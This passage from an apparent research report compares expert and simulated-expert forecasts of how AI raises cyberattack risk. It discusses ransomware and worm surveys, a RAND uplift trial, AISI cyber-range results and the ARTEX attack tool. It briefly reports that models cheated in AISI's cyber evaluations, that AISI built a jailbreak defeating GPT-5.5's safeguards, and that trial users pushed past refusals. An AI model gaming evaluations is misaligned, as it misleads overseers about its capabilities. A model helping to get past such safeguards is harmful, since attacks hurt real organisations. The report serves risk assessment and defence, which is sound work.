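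When the researchers reworded the question, all ten simulated experts started within 6% of $550,000, but their first-round estimates spread out as capability rose. In the Opus 4.1 panel, the highest estimate was 4% above the lowest for the easiest task and 56% above it for the hardest. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the gap grew from 5% to 15%. Simulated experts' disagreement can therefore widen with capability even when measured as a ratio, at least for this factor.

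The same ambiguity may explain part of SaferAI's own comparison. An estimate of $165,000 is exactly 70% below one of $550,000, and 70% is the largest gap that Murray and colleagues report for quantities. Murray and colleagues used a different model and different prompts, so the match could be a coincidence. Even if it isn't, the ambiguity couldn't account for a tenfold gap in total risk, because with recovery costs of $650,000 per attack, using the higher ransom figure instead of the lower one raises total damage per attack by only about half.

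### Can copies of one model really disagree?

Giving a model a persona changes what it focuses on but does not add to what it has learned. For example, a prompt that describes ten years of monitoring networks does not supply anything a person would have seen in that time.

Lorenz and Fritz measured how much the personas affected the estimates. In the first round of the ransomware study, estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points per task between personas on the same model, and by 4.8 between models given the same persona. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. In the malware study, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the average estimate by only 2 to 3 points.

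Some simple statistics show why this matters. Suppose each expert's error has a part that the whole panel shares and a part of its own. Averaging reduces the experts' own errors but leaves the shared one untouched. If the errors of *n* experts have a correlation of ρ with one another, the panel is worth this many independent experts:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If simulated experts' errors had a correlation of 0.9, a figure chosen for illustration, five of them would count as about 1.1 independent experts, and so would a thousand. Human experts share errors too, but if their errors had a correlation of 0.3, a panel of nine would count as about 2.6 independent experts.

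The spread within a panel reflects only the errors that its members don't share. If each of the five simulated experts is typically wrong by 10 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, their estimates will have a standard deviation of about 3 points. Someone who took them for independent experts would expect their average to be within 1 or 2 points of the truth, but it would typically be wrong by almost 10.

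So close agreement in a simulated panel mostly shows that the model gives stable answers. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the spread within a panel can show which questions are most uncertain, but not how uncertain they are. They recommend looking at first-round answers and differences between models instead. That is better than relying on one model, but it would not have exposed the ransom problem, because most simulated experts on both models chose the same starting point.

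### The eight scenarios without human estimates

Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced every estimate of uplift in the other eight scenarios, which range from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. The comparison with humans covers only one kind of ransomware attack at one attacker tier. The human reviewer who checked for implausible values could catch an extreme estimate, but would be less likely to notice if every estimate were somewhat too low.

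One problem is that the simulated experts' answers for state-of-the-art AI imply that total risk falls below the baseline in two scenarios, top-tier espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, and they often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

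For example, if the baseline number of groups is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 40, the formula that SaferAI used for quantities gives an average of 13.5. If a simulated expert also gives 10 as the most likely number, but with a range of 8 to 12, the average is 10. The estimated number of groups falls by 26%, even though nobody thinks AI has deterred any. If attempts and damage also fell by 26%, total risk would fall by more than half.

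The other scenarios could also have this effect, hidden by increases in other factors. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but suggest that the results are useful for comparing risks. Even comparisons are doubtful if some baselines are more lopsided than others, because the scenarios with more lopsided baselines lose more of their estimated uplift. For instance, the models show little increase in the number of groups attacking large firms, but a clear increase for small ones. AI may do little to make larger firms feasible targets, or the narrower ranges may partly explain the difference.

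A human panel could check the eight simulated scenarios by estimating a few quantity factors for only two of them, amateur phishing and state espionage. The attackers in these two differ most from the ransomware groups in the original comparison. If the simulated estimates were too low by a similar proportion in both, researchers could correct for it. If the errors differed, the rankings between scenarios would be unreliable as well.

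## What do experts expect if AI helps more attackers build computer worms?

Experts expect that a hugely damaging computer worm would become about three times as likely if AI let many more hackers write powerful exploits. A *worm* is malware that spreads from one computer to another without the attacker breaking into each one. An *exploit* is code that uses a software flaw to take control of a computer.

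Halstead and Righetti (2026) report the survey behind this estimate in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions. The survey adds human estimates for an attack other than ransomware. The cybersecurity experts and superforecasters surveyed broadly agreed about the size of the risk but not about which attackers it would come from.

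### Defining capability by its effect on people

Halstead and Righetti described AI by what it helps hackers do, rather than by the puzzles it can solve. They asked respondents to suppose that a study at the end of 2025 finds that access to the best AI models lets 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers develop an "elite exploit" in three months of full-time work. These hackers are professionals at RAND's OC2 tier.

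Because the definition states the effect on one group of attackers, respondents didn't have to cross the inference gap that divided the malware workshop.

However, anyone who wants to apply the estimates to a real AI system still has to work out how solving puzzles relates to meeting the 25% definition. A developer can check fairly easily whether a system solves a puzzle. To check whether it meets the 25% definition, the developer would have to recruit professional hackers for three months and have them try to write exploits for widely used software, which would be dangerous. The result would also depend on who counts as moderately skilled.

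The definition also covers only lone hackers and one task, so respondents still had to judge how much the same AI would help criminal groups and states, and whether it would help lone hackers write the rest of the worm.

Researchers have used similar definitions for biological risks. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI that raises the success rate of science and engineering undergraduates by 10 percentage points. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters, includes a test-based definition, in which AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI had this capability and several others.

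The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the same project also asked about AI that enables 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza. Asking one panel about both test scores and practical help is a promising way to study the inference gap. If experts expect the same risk from AI with a certain test score as from AI that helps 10% of non-experts, that suggests how much practical help they infer from the score.

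### Why elite exploits matter

Halstead and Righetti define an elite exploit as one that works without the victim doing anything, lets the attacker run any code with an administrator's powers or higher, and is effective against more than 10 million computers. They argue that such exploits are the main thing attackers lack for building a *data-damaging worm*, which wipes, encrypts or corrupts data on many computers.

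Halstead and Righetti's main evidence is from 2017. That April, a group called the Shadow Brokers published elite exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). North Korea used one in the WannaCry worm in May, apparently to raise money, and Russia used two in the NotPetya worm in June, to damage Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused $1 billion to $4 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. In the dataset they use, these are the only major worms since 2009.

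Less skilled attackers used to release worms often. Thirteen of the 17 major worms in the dataset date from 1999 to 2004, and individuals probably made many of them. Email filters and faster software updates then made worms much harder to build. Brokers now pay millions of dollars for an elite exploit, while the code that encrypts a victim's files costs about $1,000. The price of elite exploits would probably collapse if thousands of lone hackers could write them.

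But the leak also shows that an elite exploit isn't enough to produce a destructive worm. Anyone could download the NSA's exploits, and some lone hackers surely wanted to release such a worm. Yet only two states did before most computers had the update that blocked it. WannaCry's code was full of errors even though a state had made it. An unknown developer released another worm, EternalRocks, a month after the leak, but it didn't damage data and its maker soon shut it down.

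Attackers might also not need elite exploits. Reviewers told Halstead and Righetti that a worm could combine several weaker exploits or change its own code as it spreads. The survey leaves out worms that adapt, though Scientific American reports that researchers have built a prototype of one in an isolated virtual environment. The estimates therefore cover only one of the ways AI could make worms more dangerous.

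### How the survey worked

Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight experts responded, though two of the experts completed a shorter version. In December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters but only four experts responded again. The experts were people the researchers could easily reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report.

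Respondents estimated the risk in two scenarios. The *baseline* scenario assumes no further improvement in AI, so it includes whatever help attackers already had in 2025. The *uplift* scenario assumes AI that meets the 25% definition, and that its developer publishes the model's files without safeguards. (A separate set of questions covered other ways of releasing the model.)

Before answering, respondents read a 16-page version of the report without the researchers' own estimates. They didn't discuss their answers or see anyone else's, so their answers are more independent than those in the malware workshop, but nobody could point out a misreading or a forgotten argument. The superforecasters' track record is only limited evidence that their answers here are accurate, because they built it on questions with known outcomes and feedback, which most of these questions will never have.

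The survey had experts estimate the risk in two ways. Experts in the first wave directly estimated how likely a very damaging worm was and how much damage worms would do in a year. Experts in both waves also estimated the parts of a risk model, and the published estimates of those parts come from the second wave. The two sets of results therefore come from partly different groups of experts, who answered several months apart.

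### A rise of two to five times

The first direct question was about the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. In the uplift scenario, the median expert put it at 41%, 3.5 times the baseline, and the median superforecaster put it at 15%, three times the baseline. Those multiples imply baselines of about 12% and 5%.

Respondents also estimated the total damage from data-damaging worms in 2026. The median expert's estimate rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion, and the median superforecaster's from about $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti describe this as a two- to fivefold increase.

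Their risk model instead multiplies separate estimates. For each of RAND's five tiers, it takes the chance that an attacker could build a worm (capability) and the chance that at least one attacker in the tier would release one if able (willingness). It then combines the tiers:

Expected damage = [1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)] × damage per worm

Each *p* is one tier's capability times its willingness, and the part in square brackets is the chance that at least one tier attacks. The model counts only the first major worm of the year, because that attack could prompt better defences or inspire imitators. The estimated added damage in the uplift scenario is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The upper ends of the model's 90% intervals are 10 to 100 times the lower ends.

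The model may understate the risk from lone hackers because, unlike the formula in Murray and colleagues' methodology paper, it has no term for their number. Suppose AI gives each lone professional a 2% chance of being able to build a complete worm. The chance of an attack is 2% if only one is willing to release it, but 87% if 100 are willing and their chances are independent. The model gives about 2% in both cases because it treats everyone in a tier as equally capable. Halstead and Righetti estimate that there are 10,000 to 100,000 OC2 hackers, and say that a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better.

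### Comparing the direct estimates with the model

The answers to the two direct questions imply very different amounts of damage. Halstead and Righetti converted the baseline chance of a $10 billion worm into expected yearly damage by assuming that such a worm would cause $10 billion to $100 billion in damage. Their estimates were $2.4 billion a year for the experts (90% interval $470 million to $12 billion) and $990 million for the superforecasters ($110 million to $7.8 billion). If the damage per worm stays the same in the uplift scenario, expected yearly damage would be 3.5 times as high for the experts, an increase of about $6 billion, and 3 times as high for the superforecasters, an increase of about $2 billion.

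| Method | Added by AI, experts | Added by AI, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $10 billion worm, converted to damage | $6 billion | $2 billion |
| Total damage from all worms | $52 billion | $23 billion |
| Risk model | roughly $1–10 billion | roughly $1–10 billion |

The first and third methods give similar results, but both use the damage per worm from Halstead and Righetti. Respondents estimated the damage themselves only in the second method, and its results are several times higher.

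Part of the difference comes from very unlikely disasters. Even in the baseline scenario, the median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026, and the median expert gave almost the same figure. That 0.1% chance adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the yearly average. The risk model gives such disasters almost no weight because its range for the damage from a worm is $1 billion to $150 billion. The upper figure is based on scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's.

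Halstead and Righetti find the baseline totals of $10 billion and $15 billion implausible. The two worms since 2009 together did about $11 billion of damage, or less than $1 billion a year. Smaller worms are unlikely to make up the difference, because worms spread exponentially and the largest few should do most of the damage. This is a good reason to doubt the totals, but we can learn little from 17 years of data about an event that respondents expect once in a thousand years.

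The relative increase is more reliable than the dollar figures, because a respondent who overestimates damage by the same factor in both scenarios still gives the right ratio. The estimated chance of a very damaging worm rises by a factor of 3 to 3.5, and estimated total damage rises by a factor of about 3.3 to 4.5.

### How people can agree on a total and not on its parts

Halstead and Righetti found that estimates of expected damage from the experts, the superforecasters and themselves were usually within a factor of ten of one another. The estimates for each kind of attacker differed much more. The table gives the second-wave baseline medians, first for experts and then for superforecasters. The last column is the product of the previous three, so it only approximates the results of the full model, which uses whole distributions rather than medians.

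| Attacker | Willing to release a worm | Can write an elite exploit | Can do the rest | Yearly chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: hobbyist | 90% / 99% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| OC2: lone professional | 85% / 99% | 0% / 0.5% | 0% / 7% | 0% / under 0.1% |
| OC3: team of ten | 60% / 90% | 1% / 25% | 5% / 50% | under 0.1% / 11% |
| OC4: states such as North Korea and Iran | 57% / 18% | 27% / 70% | 55% / 95% | 8% / 12% |
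| OC5: most capable states | 35% / 5% | 94% / 95% | 98% / 99% | 32% / 5% |
| At least one attack | | | | 38% / 26% |

The experts put the yearly chance for OC4 states at 8%, and the superforecasters put it at 12%. These estimates are close because two larger disagreements nearly cancel. Compared with the superforecasters, the experts think these states are about three times as likely to be willing but less than a quarter as likely to be able.

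Differences between the two groups' estimates for each tier can also partly cancel in the total. Most of the risk the experts estimate comes from the most capable states (OC5), while most of the risk the superforecasters estimate comes from OC3 teams and OC4 states. The totals are 38% for the experts and 26% for the superforecasters, much closer than their figures for OC3 or OC5.

The same calculation with the researchers' own medians gives 4%, about a ninth of the experts' figure, because the researchers think OC3 groups and states would rarely want to release a worm. Estimates that agree "within an order of magnitude" can therefore still differ widely.

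Some of the agreement is also built into the method. All three sets of estimates use the same range for damage per worm, so they can differ only in the chance of an attack, which can't exceed 100%. Halstead and Righetti moved their estimates of mid-tier attackers' ability to write exploits towards the survey's answers because the evidence was ambiguous. The respondents had just read a paper arguing that elite exploits were harder than the other steps, and all of them agreed.

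### The arguments about states and mid-tier attackers

Across all respondents, estimates of willingness to release a worm ranged from close to 0% to more than 60% for every tier. For states, past cases give reasons for both high and low estimates. North Korea has already released a data-damaging worm, WannaCry, needs money because of sanctions, and has few computers on the internet that a worm could hit. But WannaCry brought in only about $250,000 in ransom, while North Korean hackers later stole up to $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange. Russia released NotPetya during its conflict with Ukraine, but the worm also spread to Russian companies. Someone who expects wars between capable states will estimate a higher risk than someone who thinks states learned from the 2017 worms.

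There is less evidence about mid-tier attackers' skill. Halstead and Righetti estimate that developing an elite exploit costs $100,000 to $1 million, which an OC3 team could afford. But most of the elite exploits investigators have caught in use since 2020 came from states or from companies that sell them spyware, and those companies could count as OC3 or OC4. North Korea's use of a leaked exploit might mean that it couldn't write its own, or that it didn't want to waste a valuable one on a worm.

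Some experts answered 1% to 5% on OC4 states' ability to write elite exploits, and others answered more than 50%. Only four experts answered in the second wave, so the median of 27% is halfway between the two middle answers and may not be close to any of their answers.

### Did disagreement grow in the uplift scenario?

The medians from the direct questions show how far apart the two groups were in each scenario.

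| | Baseline | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of a $10 billion worm:** experts / superforecasters | 12% / 5% | 41% / 15% |
| Gap in percentage points | 7 | 26 |
| Higher chance ÷ lower | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Higher odds ÷ lower | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| **Total damage:** experts / superforecasters | $15 billion / $10 billion | $67 billion / $33 billion |
| Gap in dollars | $5 billion | $34 billion |
| Higher damage ÷ lower | 1.5 | 2.0 |

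The gap between experts' estimates grew by every measure. Their estimates of the chance of a $10 billion worm started low, which left plenty of room to rise, so the wider gap fits the idea that the 100% ceiling on probabilities hid disagreement in the larger SaferAI study. However, the two studies asked different people about different things.

This is weak evidence that disagreement grows with capability. The ratio between the two groups' probabilities rose only because the experts' estimate increased 3.5-fold and the superforecasters' threefold, and rounding could account for much of that difference. With so few experts, one changed answer could also move their median a lot. And the gap between the two medians does not measure the spread of individual answers, which could shrink within both groups while the gap stayed the same.

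Even precise measurements at two capability levels couldn't establish a trend. The same two numbers could result if disagreement rose steadily with capability, jumped and then leveled off, or peaked between the two levels and started to fall. The uplift scenario also adds the release of the model's files without safeguards, so some of the extra disagreement could be about the effects of that release rather than capability.

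To separate these possibilities, researchers could ask the same people about AI that helps 5%, 25% and 75% of lone hackers, keeping the release conditions the same. The biological survey already has three points, at its baseline, 10% and 50%. For worms, Halstead and Righetti suggest a larger survey in which respondents see one another's reasons and revise their answers. Comparing the spread of answers before and after revision would show how much of the disagreement comes from arguments that some respondents had not considered.

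## Have trials and events since then settled any of the disagreement?

Evidence from 2026 has weakened one of the main reasons for expecting little uplift, but it hasn't shown whose estimates of harm were right. In the malware workshop, the sceptics of Group B argued that few criminals could build an effective set-up around a language model. Attackers can now download such a set-up instead of building it. AI systems have also reached or passed some capability levels that the 2025 panels had to imagine, but data on the resulting damage are still too poor to test the panels' estimates.

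### A randomised trial with 157 people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned RAND to run a *human uplift study*. Such studies measure how access to AI changes people's performance, usually through a randomised trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe that these studies increasingly inform decisions about how to govern and deploy AI.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run between September 2025 and January 2026. In it, 157 people, some novices and some more technical, attempted three attack chains, each a series of steps to complete from start to finish. The chains covered network operations, attacks on an operating system, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half the participants could use AI models such as GPT-5, Claude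 Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. The differences in speed and most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant, so chance could explain them.

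AI may still have made a difference. Suppose, for illustration, that 38% of 40 novices with AI completed the easiest chain, compared with 20% of 40 novices without it. The 95% confidence interval for the 18-point gap would run from about −2 to 38 points, which includes both no uplift and a very large one.

We learn even less from the harder chains, because completion rates were close to zero. AI could have taken people from a tenth of the way to halfway without changing how many finished. But Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. They suggest AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to carry on, rather than improving their work at every step.

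Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point, and 40% of these needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured uplift from models with safeguards, while the panels estimated it for attackers with unrestricted access, so the trial's result and the panels' estimates could differ and both be right.

### From novices to criminal groups

The trial is most informative about people who want to become attackers. If the chatbots of 2025 rarely helped beginners complete an attack, they were unlikely to lead to many new criminal groups. That fits what SaferAI's nine experts expected of weak systems.

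The trial is much less informative about an OC3 group of experienced professionals. Such a group might gain less from AI than a novice because it already has the skills AI supplies, or more because it can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions. A state's best teams differ even more from the trial's participants.

Evidence from a hacking contest suggests that skilled people may gain more from AI than novices. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (SecurityBrief US, 2026) reports that the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Experienced teams became considerably more productive with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. But if teams chose for themselves whether to use AI, as is usual in a contest, the two groups may have differed in other ways. RAND's trial avoids that problem by assigning people at random,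 but the larger gain it found for novices could be due to chance, so it remains unclear who gains most.

### The same challenges without the human

RAND's trial report came out in May 2026, and its result was out of date about a month later. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported results from giving the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands and work through a task by itself. With the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved every challenge in under an hour, and all of them together cost less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and intervened only when a process got stuck.

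The human participants had eight hours and the help of chatbots. The newer models were better and were also allowed to act, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of those two changes. The researchers also operated the tool themselves, so they didn't test whether novices could install it and get past refusals. In at least one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the target, which makes that run look easier than it would have been on a fresh system.

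Even so, the result undermines Group B's doubt that criminals could set up such a tool, since by the spring of 2026 they no longer had to build one themselves. It doesn't show that the group's final estimate of 38% was too low, because the group's other objection, that contest puzzles are unlike real malware work, still stands.

### Have models reached the levels the panels imagined?

The most direct check would use scores on Cybench and BountyBench, the tests that SaferAI used to define its capability levels. AISI's own tests provide an indirect check. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model in SaferAI's 2025 analysis, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. Anthropic's later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's longest tasks, which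 take experts at least eight hours.

The hardest puzzle in the malware workshop took the fastest human team five and a half hours, so Mythos Preview can probably solve puzzles of about that difficulty. However, the fastest team in a contest may be much quicker than the experts whose times AISI uses. It's harder to say whether any model has saturated BountyBench, because that test uses flaws in real software and its hardest task is less like the puzzles AISI describes.

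High scores can also mislead. According to AISI, models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, and giving them more computing power changed how capable they appeared.

SaferAI's top level describes a system that can only just solve the hardest task in the test. A later model that can do much more gets the same perfect score, so the experts' estimates for a system that saturates the test are not estimates for the strongest model available in December 2026.

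### Attacks on simulated networks

Contest puzzles leave out the long sequence of decisions in a real intrusion. AISI tests whether a model can handle that sequence by using *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that the model has to attack from beginning to end.

| Range | What makes it hard | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32 steps across about 20 machines; about 20 hours' work for a human expert | Mythos Preview solved it in 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
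| Cooling Tower | No model had solved it before | Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | Stronger security and no deliberately planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11 completed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

The Zero Energy results are the closest of these to a real intrusion. AISI announced them on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). This cyber range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The models started without login credentials and had to gain administrative control of the research systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). They formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools.

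Twelve successes in twelve runs are impressive but don't establish that the model will almost always succeed. A model that succeeds 80% of the time has about a 7% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. All the runs also took place on one network, so they show that the model can repeat its success there, but not that it would succeed as reliably on other networks.

AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models pose as machines inside the network and skip the intended first stage. The range had automated protection on its computers but no security team, and AISI had switched off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation. The models' safeguards were off too.

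Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Although some differences between the range and reality made the test easier, Haigh also notes in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Small firms like those in SaferAI's ransomware scenario often have poorly configured systems and little monitoring.

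The range results also provide evidence on the dispute between the malware workshop's two groups. If Group A is right, models that solve harder puzzles should also get further through a network, and broadly they do. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did exceptionally well on AISI's longest single tasks and also solved The Last Ones.

But models that do well on single tasks don't always do as well on multi-step attacks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.5 on single tasks. On The Last Ones, a multi-step test, it fell behind Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5. AISI can't tell whether models get stuck on this test because they lack hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan.

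These findings support Group A on undefended networks, though they are also partly consistent with Group B's view that many connected problems are harder than one. They provide little evidence about defended networks. For example, SaferAI's experts disagreed over whether AI's trial and error would set off alarms, and no alarm in these ranges led a human to respond.

### What attackers have done

In November 2026, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools and automates much of an intrusion. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that both criminals and states have used it. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and the FBI says people with minimal expertise can run complex attacks with it. ARTEX's developer denied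 responsibility for the attacks and removed the original, but copies and a commercial version still circulate.

Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that criminals stole the personal information of about 67,000 people in attacks on South Korean financial institutions. In another attack, on a cloud backup service, they gained access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

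Some of SaferAI's nine experts doubted that groups would launch many more attacks, because more attacks would attract attention. Attackers use ARTEX even though its traffic may well trigger alerts. According to the FBI, its speed leaves defenders little time to respond. So at least some attackers will accept being noticed if they can finish quickly.

The NCSC has seen a similar pattern in Britain. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the agency found a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and the tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked, but the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper. That suggests volume uplift more than efficacy uplift, although calculating either would require the number of failed attacks, which the NCSC's description does not include.

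### Why these attacks can't test the saturation estimates

For the strongest system, the nine experts' median estimates imply six times the baseline number of attempts. Nobody can check that figure against the attacks of 2026, partly because the attackers mostly used weaker systems. The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the main ones used on the ARTEX installations it examined, because they were cheap, capable enough and had no noticeable safeguards.

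Attackers may not be limited to weaker models for long. AISI found that the leading publicly downloadable models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. The gap could widen again. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models. Safeguards on closed models can also fail. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test of GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version.

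Defenders have been using AI too. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the British government, for example, is testing frontier models for its own cyber defence. Suppose that AI lets attackers make six times as many successful attacks, but only one group in five has access to a strong enough system. If the other groups carry on as before, the total doubles. If better defences then stop half of these attacks, the total returns to its original level. An analyst who saw no change in the total might conclude that AI had no effect, even though it multiplied the attacks of groups with access by six.

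The damage is also hard to count. The compromise of the backup service could count as one attack or as more than 2,250. Neither the number of customers nor the number of people whose data criminals stole gives a cost in dollars. In addition, SaferAI's estimates were for ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, not data theft from banks.

It is often unclear whether attackers used AI. After an attack in November on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, the prime minister told a parliamentary committee that AI had enabled it. He didn't explain how, and other government statements were more cautious (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). In the United States, the FBI's warning coincided with failures at banks, Microsoft and the aviation regulator. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking these failures to ARTEX.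 Counting every suspected case would exaggerate AI's effect, but counting only confirmed cases would probably miss many attacks that used it.

### Wrong about when, or wrong about how much?

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI's hacking ability would improve. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, that raises the expected increase from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Two new models then beat both trends. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

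The worm survey's forecasts also look too slow. The median expert expected AI to reach the survey's 25% threshold for elite exploits in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late. When the survey ran, AI was good at finding flaws but weak at writing exploits for them, and Mythos was a dramatic improvement.

Neither forecast has failed yet, however. Halstead and Righetti do not think AI has reached the threshold, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available when they wrote. They haven't studied its exploit-writing in depth, but find it hard to rule out that an unrestricted version would qualify. Reaching the threshold depends on both what developers release and what their models can do, and a forecaster could be right about only one of these.

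The respondents estimated the damage on the assumption that AI had reached the threshold by the end of 2025, so an error about the date wouldn't show that they were wrong about the harm.

Suppose an expert thinks that AI past the threshold would add $6 billion of expected damage a year, but gives it a 5% chance of being available next year. The added risk for that year is $300 million. If the expert raises the chance to 50% after seeing Mythos, the added risk becomes $3 billion, even though the expert's estimate of the damage such AI would cause hasn't changed.

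The date can still affect the harm indirectly. If AI crosses the threshold in 2027, defenders may already have spent a year using similar models to fix flaws. The survey's scenario for 2026 did not include this defensive work.

Testing the harm estimates will take much longer. Once AI is past the threshold, the median expert's estimate implies a 59% chance of a year without a $10 billion worm, and the median superforecaster's implies an 85% chance. One such year would therefore favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.4. It would take more than six in a row to favour them by a factor of ten, and both AI and defences would change a great deal in that time.

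The age of the estimates is also a problem. The NCSC advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, and both SaferAI panels and the first wave of the worm survey date from 2025.

### Measuring the costliest step

Researchers could shrink the inference gap by measuring what an attack costs and how AI changes that cost. Aguirre and colleagues recommend focusing on *bottleneck tasks*, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

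Suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $80,000 to develop an exploit. A group with $1 million can afford ten attacks. If AI cuts the cost of the exploit by 90%, each attack costs $28,000 and the group can afford 35. If AI instead cuts every other cost by 90%, each attack costs $82,000 and the group can afford 12. Two models with the same average score across all the steps could therefore have very different effects.

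NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop a complete exploit for a known vulnerability. That step is close to the worm study's bottleneck, but a high score would not show that the exploit met the survey's definition of elite.

AISI's ranges give some idea of what a whole attack might cost. The median run on Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. AISI estimates that a full-length run on its ranges costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so even if a model at that price succeeded only once in 50 runs, each success would cost about $60. This low cost per success might help explain why ARTEX's users favour cheap models, but on a real network the 49 failures could also alert the defenders.

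Estimating uplift from these costs requires a baseline, such as what a human group would spend on the same network without AI. AISI did not measure how much its models would help a human attacker. Researchers also could not infer from a lower cost whether a newcomer could win a ransomware operator's trust or whether a victim would pay.

Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, as does AISI, so that the cost of an attack would include the risk of being caught. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will also run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. That would separately measure breaking into a network and spreading through it, two steps that SaferAI's experts had to estimate from descriptions of test tasks.

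## What should disagreement change in decisions on release and safeguards?

Expert disagreement matters to a release decision only when some estimates favour releasing an AI system and others favour restricting it. Suppose restricting a system for a year would cost $1 billion in lost benefits and prevent all the damage attackers would otherwise do with it. If half of a panel expects $0.1 billion of added damage and the other half expects $0.3 billion, their estimates differ by a factor of three. But the developer should release the system either way, because restriction would cost more than the damage it prevented.

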